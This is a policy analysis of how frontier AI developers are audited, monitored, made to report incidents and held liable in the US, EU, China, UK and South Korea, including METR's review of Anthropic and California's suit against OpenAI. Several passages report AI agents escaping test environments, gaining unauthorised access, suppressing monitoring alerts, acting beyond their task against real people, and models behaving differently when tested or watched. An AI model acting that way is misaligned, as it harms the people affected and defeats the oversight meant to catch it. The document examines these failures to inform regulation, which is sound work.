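In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to use any. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits. New York's amended law largely follows SB 53, so Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028, which gives auditors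 time to prepare but leaves two years in which developers must follow their frameworks without a required outside check.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is due to produce results sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it has four layers of oversight and that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

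Reuters reports that the six companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, a month before the government's minimum standards for internal controls are due. Unless those standards come early, the auditors will start work without a standard to apply. The accord's wording is also loose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a promise to work with external "auditors or evaluators", which a company could meet by paying someone to test its models without letting anyone examine how it decides to release them.

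Britain has no equivalent duty. AISI has been testing models since November 2023 and had covered more than 30 by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had mostly shared its results with the companies and within government. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not seek to "mandate requirements". AISI wants to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

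Under South Korea's law, companies should try to get outside certification before they sell a high-impact AI system, and government bodies should favour certified products. Singapore also relies on encouragement. It offers free testing software, and in February 2025 it began a pilot programme to develop good practice in testing generative AI applications.

| Arrangement | Main checker | Mainly checks | Compulsory? |
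|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, with outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | The model | Evaluation is; signing the Code is not |
| China's framework 3.0 | Company, third party and regulator | Both | No |
| China's industry commitments | Company | The model | No |
| California and New York | Developer | The model | Yes, but without an outside check |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent auditor | The developer's conduct | Yes |
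| White House Accord | Internal teams and outside auditors or evaluators | The developer's conduct | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government scientists | The model | No |
| South Korea | Developer; certification encouraged | The model or system | Risk assessment is; certification is not |

### Following one claim to a verdict

Suppose a developer sells agents that handle customer accounts and says they cannot act outside their permissions. An auditor first has to make this claim specific enough that evidence could contradict it. The auditor must establish whether it covers only the agents that customers use or also those that write the company's own software, and whether a permission is whatever the computer allows or what the user meant to allow. The auditor must also establish what "cannot" means, because an agent without a password to the payroll system is unable to open it, while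 an agent that has the password and an instruction not to use it could open the system at any time, even if it never has.

The auditor would then need at least:

- a complete list of the agents, their accounts and the systems they can reach
- the access settings on the live systems, as well as the written policy
- the results of tests in which evaluators tried to make the agents exceed their permissions
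- activity records that the agents cannot edit, and matching records from someone else, such as the company that hosts the servers
- the results of planted violations, which show how many the company's monitoring software catches
- a history of past incidents and of changes to the agents, and interviews with the staff involved

The list of agents may be incomplete. If an engineer sets up an agent and forgets to register it, an auditor who checks every agent on the list will still miss it.

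Test results can also support weaker conclusions than they seem to. If the agents make no forbidden moves in 1,000 test runs, the auditor can be fairly confident only that the true rate of violations is below 0.3%. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If customers run the agents a million times a month, a rate below 0.3% still allows for up to 3,000 violations a month. The calculation assumes that agents behave in tests as they do at work.

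The company might reply that its monitor has found only 18 violations in the past three months. To interpret this number, the auditor needs to know what share of violations the monitor misses. If the monitor caught 90 of 100 planted violations, a reasonable estimate of the total is 18 ÷ 0.9, or 20. But if real violations are subtler than the planted ones and the monitor catches only half of them, the estimate rises to 36. METR has tested the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies sometimes allow this kind of check.

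Auditors who read the records directly can still miss rare violations. If 400 of 4 million sessions contain a violation, an auditor who reads 2,000 sessions at random has about an 18% chance of finding one. Auditors would do better to start with sessions in which the computer refused an agent access, since an agent that tried one forbidden action may have tried others. AI can read all the records, but it was often unreliable in the investigation of OpenAI's agents.

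Finally, an audit verdict applies only to the system as it was when tested. The developer may update the model or connect it to a new payment system the next day. An auditor should therefore state which versions and dates the verdict covers and which changes would require a new audit.

In this case, the auditor might conclude that the access settings blocked every attempt in the tests and the known violations were few and minor, but the evidence doesn't support the word "cannot". Financial auditors have standard terms for such results. They can approve the accounts, approve them with exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they saw too little evidence. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, so readers must judge for themselves how serious a criticism is.

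METR (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict in a real review. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report based only on the report's evidence, but its own tests of the model and other later evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion.

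This example shows why an audit should report separately on whether a claim is correct and how strong the evidence for it is. A company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may reach the wrong one for its next model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its next major review, a much deeper one in the autumn of 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for control because the self-acceleration that TC260 warns about would leave people less time to find and correct faults, though it is a separate question from whether a model obeys.

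METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to those models. In that respect, METR worked more like an auditor than an evaluator.

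Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up at that point, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These safeguards are valuable because outsiders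 would not otherwise know that the published evidence was incomplete, but a reader who disagrees with METR's interpretation still has no way to test it.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and withholding the information would even serve safety if releasing it would speed up a race between developers. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell which is the case. METR could, since it saw the evidence, but it recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

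The assessment exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

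This small gap matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. An outside review can thus draw attention to a borderline case that a company has described more favorably.

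### Models that recognise tests

METR could take Anthropic's test scores as a starting point, but such scores are becoming less reliable as evidence of good behaviour. CAICT cites research in which capable models behaved more safely in tests than in realistic use. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports a similar finding by AISI, that models sometimes change their performance when someone is monitoring them.

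An agent may pass a test because it noticed it was being tested, so oversight has to rely more on monitoring during use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

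The measurements come from tests, some in simulated settings, so they don't show how often agents escape notice in ordinary use. But the trend is worrying because several of the checks described above assume that monitoring works. The auditor in the permissions example could divide 18 by 0.9 only because the monitor's detection rate was known and stable. If each new model is harder to monitor, that rate goes out of date with every release.

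AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) recommends keeping a model's written reasoning readable because other methods cannot yet fully replace it. Governments could ask developers to report whether changes in training have made a model's reasoning harder to follow, which none of the frameworks compared here clearly requires. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the companies tightened security after the breakouts of summer 2026 although their ability to detect a loss of control had not improved as fast as their models.

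Testers can lose control of a system too. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task, and it paused its riskiest tests of this kind. By October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests, and it could resume most of them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A law that required many more outside evaluations would therefore also have to set security standards for the evaluators, because a small firm that tested a dangerous model on a badly isolated computer could itself cause an accident.

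### Whether the auditors are independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from such work under the standards that apply to accountants.

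Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison supports Gyges's argument more than Amodei's, because a bank supervisor can order a bank to change its behaviour and the bank can't remove the supervisor. METR has at least some of a supervisor's access, but none of the supervisor's power.

There are good replies to the charge that METR is too friendly to Anthropic. It discloses its ties, takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, and has repeatedly criticised the company publicly, as the reviews of May and November show. Anthropic's stated policy bars evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. But METR does depend on Anthropic for access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that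 the company provides the team's equipment and office space, and an evaluator that expects to need the same access next year has a reason to soften its criticism.

Commercial auditors could have worse conflicts of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other Enron work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and set up a public board to inspect audit firms. AI auditing has no such board. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also has a commercial partnership with the company. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's business, but a stricter rule might forbid the arrangement.

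China's CAICT is a state institute, so a company's payments probably influence it less than they would a private firm. But it led the drafting of the industry's commitments, promotes them through its industry alliance, and plans to help carry them out through disclosure and testing. If the commitments proved too weak, CAICT would have to criticise its own work. Its independence from the government is also doubtful, which matters most when the system under test belongs to the state.

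A regulator could reduce most of these conflicts by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company for the audit. The auditor would then have no reason to please the company to be rehired. This wouldn't solve the shortage of expertise, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. Excluding all of them might leave independent auditors who lack the expertise to notice when a company misleads them. A more practical rule would require auditors to disclose their ties, and would bar those with a financial stake in the company or a recent job there.

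### Access without publication

Companies have legitimate secrets, and some evidence about dangerous models could help criminals. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives trusted outside evaluators extensive access and lets them publish their conclusions. This is much better than asking the public to trust the company alone, but the public still has to trust the evaluators.

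Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Published evidence lets rival companies learn from each other's safety work, outside scientists join the discussion, and everyone judge whether the evaluators did a good job. The last point answers Gyges fairly well, because an evaluator's friendships at a company matter less if critics can check the evaluator's reasoning.

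The November assessment shows how much this depends on the company's consent. A possible compromise is to let a second group see what the public cannot. For example, a regulator could read METR's full report on Anthropic and publish a short statement on whether the redactions were justified and whether the regulator agreed with the main findings. Companies could keep their secrets, but they would risk exposure if they redacted evidence to avoid embarrassment. The EU could already do something similar, since the Commission can demand information from developers.

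### Auditing before there are standards

Cotra also thinks the discussion of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies rarely make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify or disprove, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but if the framework promises only to "assess risks appropriately", almost any company would pass. On this view, outsiders should research the risks for now and leave certification for later.

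Others have noticed the same gap. CAICT reports that Chinese developers and laboratories have not agreed on test methods, data or measurements, so different organisations' results are hard to compare. The safety benchmark that its industry alliance runs covers content, data security and ethics, and says little about whether a model accepts correction. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point to TechCrunch, as EconoTimes reports: evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. (Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

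A supporter of compulsory audits could answer that standards often develop because people have to do the work. Britain made annual audits compulsory for companies in 1900 but had no national accounting standards until about 1970. The early audits were inconsistent, but they gave investors some protection against obvious fraud, and auditors learned from their disputes. An AI auditor today could similarly check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept its logs and reported its results honestly. A company that failed any of these basic checks would not deserve trust on harder questions.

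People may read more into a limited audit than it establishes. If an Illinois auditor reports in 2028 that a company followed its framework, the company may advertise its models as independently audited for safety. Customers could easily take this to mean that someone had confirmed the models would stay under control. To prevent that, the state could require every audit report to separate what the auditor verified about the company's conduct from what the evidence shows about its models, and to list any evidence the auditor requested but did not receive.

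## Incident reports, penalties and liability

An auditor who finds that a company has broken its own safety rules usually has no power to punish it. Whether the company is penalized depends on whether it has to report the problem, whether a regulator can fine it and whether anyone can sue. As of December 2026, the most prominent legal action over losing control of AI agents is a Californian lawsuit based on consumer-protection and nuisance law. California's AI statute has so far played a much smaller part, and its fines are very small relative to the revenue of the largest developers. The EU can impose far larger fines but has had that power for only four months.

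### Who has to report, and how fast

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can act, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

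New York will allow 72 hours from 1 January 2027, and its reports will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services.

The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the kind of harm. They run from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer
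- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

A developer has less time to report a power cut than a death, probably because other people can still limit the damage from a failing power grid, whereas it may take days to establish whether a model contributed to a death. The developer reports to the European Commission's AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

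China has no separate deadline for reporting loss of control of AI. Its internet regulator's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover damage to networks and data from several causes, including attacks and software faults. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other companies have four. An incident qualifies if, for example, it causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Whoever runs the affected network must report the incident, so the duty may fall on an AI developer's customer rather than the developer.

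### The same incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer and a hospital both learn that the developer's agent has ignored orders to stop, broken into the hospital's network and locked staff out of patient records. One patient has been seriously injured because treatment came late, but the danger has passed. The hospital has lost $2 million. The table shows when the first report would be due in each place.

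| Place | First report due | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| China, if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure | Monday 1 March, 10 a.m. | The authority for its sector, and the police |
| China, otherwise | Monday 1 March, 1 p.m. | The provincial internet regulator |
| New York | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | The Department of Financial Services |
| EU, for the cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 March | The European AI Office |
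| California | Tuesday 16 March | The Office of Emergency Services |

If other patients were still in danger, California's deadline would move to 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March. If someone had stopped the agent before it hurt anyone, the developer might not have to report to California or New York, unless the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's five-day deadline would still apply if the breach was serious.

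A report written within an hour will contain little, so China lets operators send the basic facts first and add the rest later. California gives developers time to find out what happened, but other hospitals might keep using the same faulty agent for two weeks without a warning. A short first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU and China, seems better.

The deadlines also depend on the company noticing the incident. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*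 (2026). When a deadline runs from discovery, companies with worse monitoring get more time to report. Legislators could instead make it run from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident, but companies and regulators would then argue about what such a company would have noticed.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to give details, but it also means that a report need not damage a company's reputation.

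### Fines beside revenue

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, such as failing to report an incident or to follow a published safety framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on the same day, so neither state has yet been able to penalize anyone under them.

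In South Korea the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Only a few failures can be fined, such as not telling users that they are dealing with generative AI or disobeying a government order to correct a problem. A company that provides no means of human supervision can therefore be fined only if it disobeys a ministry order to provide one. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year, which ends in January 2027.

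The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer for breaking the AI Act's rules on such models, withholding information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

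OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to bring in an amount equal to the maximum fine.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | 50 seconds | In force, but the government is holding back fines |
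| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 40 minutes | In force; no fine announced |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 2 hours | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover, here $390 million | 11 days | In force since August; no fine announced |

SB 53 has already led to at least one public accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

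Defenders of small fines argue that companies fear other consequences more. A bank may stop buying AI agents from a developer that hides accidents, and investors may value the developer less. Losing access to a market is worse than most fines. If the company in the table made a fifth of its sales in the EU, an order to withdraw its models from that market could cost it $2.6 billion a year, almost seven times the maximum EU fine. Lawsuits can also force it to hand over internal documents.

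This argument is fairly convincing about disasters that become public, but much less so about incidents that only the company knows of. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business. If it hides the incident, it has a one-in-ten chance of being found out, which would cost it $40 million in lost business and a $1 million fine. The expected cost of hiding the incident is then $4.1 million, far less than the cost of reporting it. Even a $100 million fine would raise this only to $14 million. But if the chance of discovery rose to one in two, hiding the incident would cost $20.5 million on average even with the $1 million fine, slightly more than reporting it.

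### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees can make discovery more likely because they often know about incidents that no outsider could detect. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the statute. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

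The protection is narrow and probably depends on the employee's job. A safety researcher who warns the state that an agent keeps escaping its test environment is covered if the danger is serious enough. A salesperson who reads about the same escapes in a company chat probably isn't, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report legal violations. Since many escapes break no law, the salesperson would take a considerable risk by reporting them. New York's AI law has no whistleblower protection, so employees there also depend on general labour law.

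The EU protects a wider range of whistleblowers. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive, too, mainly covers breaches of law, so an employee who reports something alarming but legal has weaker protection.

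California's complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This warning would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, though a forecast doesn't prove that the company did anything illegal.

### California's case against OpenAI

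Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls. The title page of the complaint cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's rules on public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. The emergency office had already said that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

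The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that legislators deliberately used "broad, sweeping language" to cover new kinds of misconduct as well as familiar ones. California alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also claims that these tests are a nuisance because they endanger everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

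Neither of the state's claims requires a legal definition of loss of control. The state dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Tucker and colleagues take a similar view, that the summer's events were a failure of the company more than of its models.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to databases of widely used code and to foreign government databases of health information, and obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap shows how little the public learns under a narrow reporting duty, but not that OpenAI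 broke SB 53, which doesn't require reports of most harmless incidents.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, saying the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. Boone reports that the company also pointed to its detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards. The first reply has some force, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts and a court may compare OpenAI's precautions with those of its rivals. But it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions.

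The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But in cases about misleading statements, courts can count each communication as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted hundreds of thousands of communications this way. OpenAI's penalty could therefore be very small or very large, depending on what the judge counts as a violation.

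California also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. The orders could matter most, because they could impose duties that SB 53 lacks, such as live monitoring of every dangerous test. The nuisance claim is the less certain one, because the state will have to show that the danger continues. Californian courts have accepted such claims over lead paint, but the paint was still on the walls of people's homes, whereas the attack on Hugging Face has ended and OpenAI says it has tightened its controls. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

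Other states have also used general law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit with ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Boone counts at least eight states with cases against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Those cases are about what a chatbot told people, so they may do little to settle a developer's duty to control its AI agents.

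### Promises in voluntary accords

No regulator can fine a company merely for breaking the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although a breach might hurt the company's chances of winning government contracts. A signatory that ignores the EU's Code may also be breaking the AI Act, and the Commission can fine companies that break the Act.

The Californian case suggests another route to enforcement. The state argues, in part, that OpenAI assured the public about its safeguards and then failed to follow its own internal policies. An attorney general could make the same argument against a company that falsely advertised that it had kept the accord's promises. A company that promised nothing would be safer from such a claim, so this kind of enforcement gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep safety commitments vague.

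### China's guidance for courts

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, has given judges more direct guidance on who pays when AI causes harm. On 7 September it published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the opinion is a judicial policy document, not a law or a formal judicial interpretation, but it has considerable practical authority over lower courts.

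Under article 3, fault is the default. A person harmed by AI must normally show that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless an existing law says otherwise. To judge fault, courts should consider several factors, including:

- the setting in which people used the AI, its degree of autonomy and its transparency
- the potential risks, and how far they could spread
- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
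- how well the user could foresee and control the harm

Under the opinion, autonomy is therefore one of several factors in the duty of care, and the duty doesn't necessarily rise with each increase in autonomy. Autonomy can also affect the parties differently. If a company's agent makes payments without asking, its user has less chance to prevent a mistake, so a court may expect less of the user and more of the developer.

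In *规则转译*, a commentary in Legal Daily, law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) writes that high-risk uses such as medicine and finance raise a service provider's duty of care, but liability still depends on fault. Physical products such as self-driving cars come under product liability, where the injured person normally has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether an AI product is defective should consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control its user has.

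Suppose the same model runs a warehouse robot and a software agent, and misreads an instruction in each. If the robot breaks a worker's arm, the worker can rely on product liability, but if the agent deletes a shop's customer records, the shop probably has to prove fault. Sun justifies the distinction on the grounds that generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone. That is sensible for a chatbot, but less so for an agent that can change settings in a hospital or a power grid.

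When a car only assists its driver, the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains that each pays according to its responsibility, or equally if a court cannot separate their shares. Shen also says that developers of open-source AI can be exempt, since they give their work away and cannot control what others do with it. This encourages open development, but someone harmed by a modified open model may have only an anonymous user to sue.

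The opinion's rule on evidence may be the part that helps victims most. According to Sun, if a company controls electronic records and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may presume that the other side's claim about them is true. The shop owner can't see the agent's logs, so without this rule the developer could win by withholding them. A company that kept no logs might still benefit, unless courts treated the missing records as a sign of fault.

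The court chose fault-based liability partly to avoid discouraging a young industry, according to Zhao. Its judicial committee also wanted to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, the court newspaper reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). The article also mentions two Chinese cases over false statements invented by AI. The provider won the first, but the court held the provider liable in the other, in which the AI had made up criminal charges. Chinese courts are already deciding who is liable for AI's mistakes, although these cases involved false statements, not escaped agents.

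The EU's revised product liability directive will go further for consumers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, even when it isn't part of a physical device. If an agent destroyed a person's private files, that person could claim compensation without proving negligence. Companies can't use the directive, so the shop in the example and Hugging Face would still need another legal basis for a claim.

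### The dispute over federal pre-emption

In the United States, much of this enforcement depends on the states, and President Trump's administration has tried to limit their power over AI. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced that a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose the plan. Congress left the provision out of the defence bill.

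Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override such laws. Congress had not passed one by early December, so the state laws still stand.

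Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. State rules do differ. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours. But a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and SB 53 already allows California to accept reports under an equivalent federal rule. The attorneys general reply that states need to be free to use their existing laws and develop new approaches to the risks. Their case is strongest while there is no federal duty to report incidents, because pre-emption now would replace binding rules with a voluntary accord. The public would lose much less from pre-emption if Congress first created a similar federal duty.

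Federal pre-emption might not stop California's lawsuit, because the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law apply to every kind of business. The House's version of the 2025 moratorium exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. A federal law without that exemption could block cases like California's as well as the state AI statutes.
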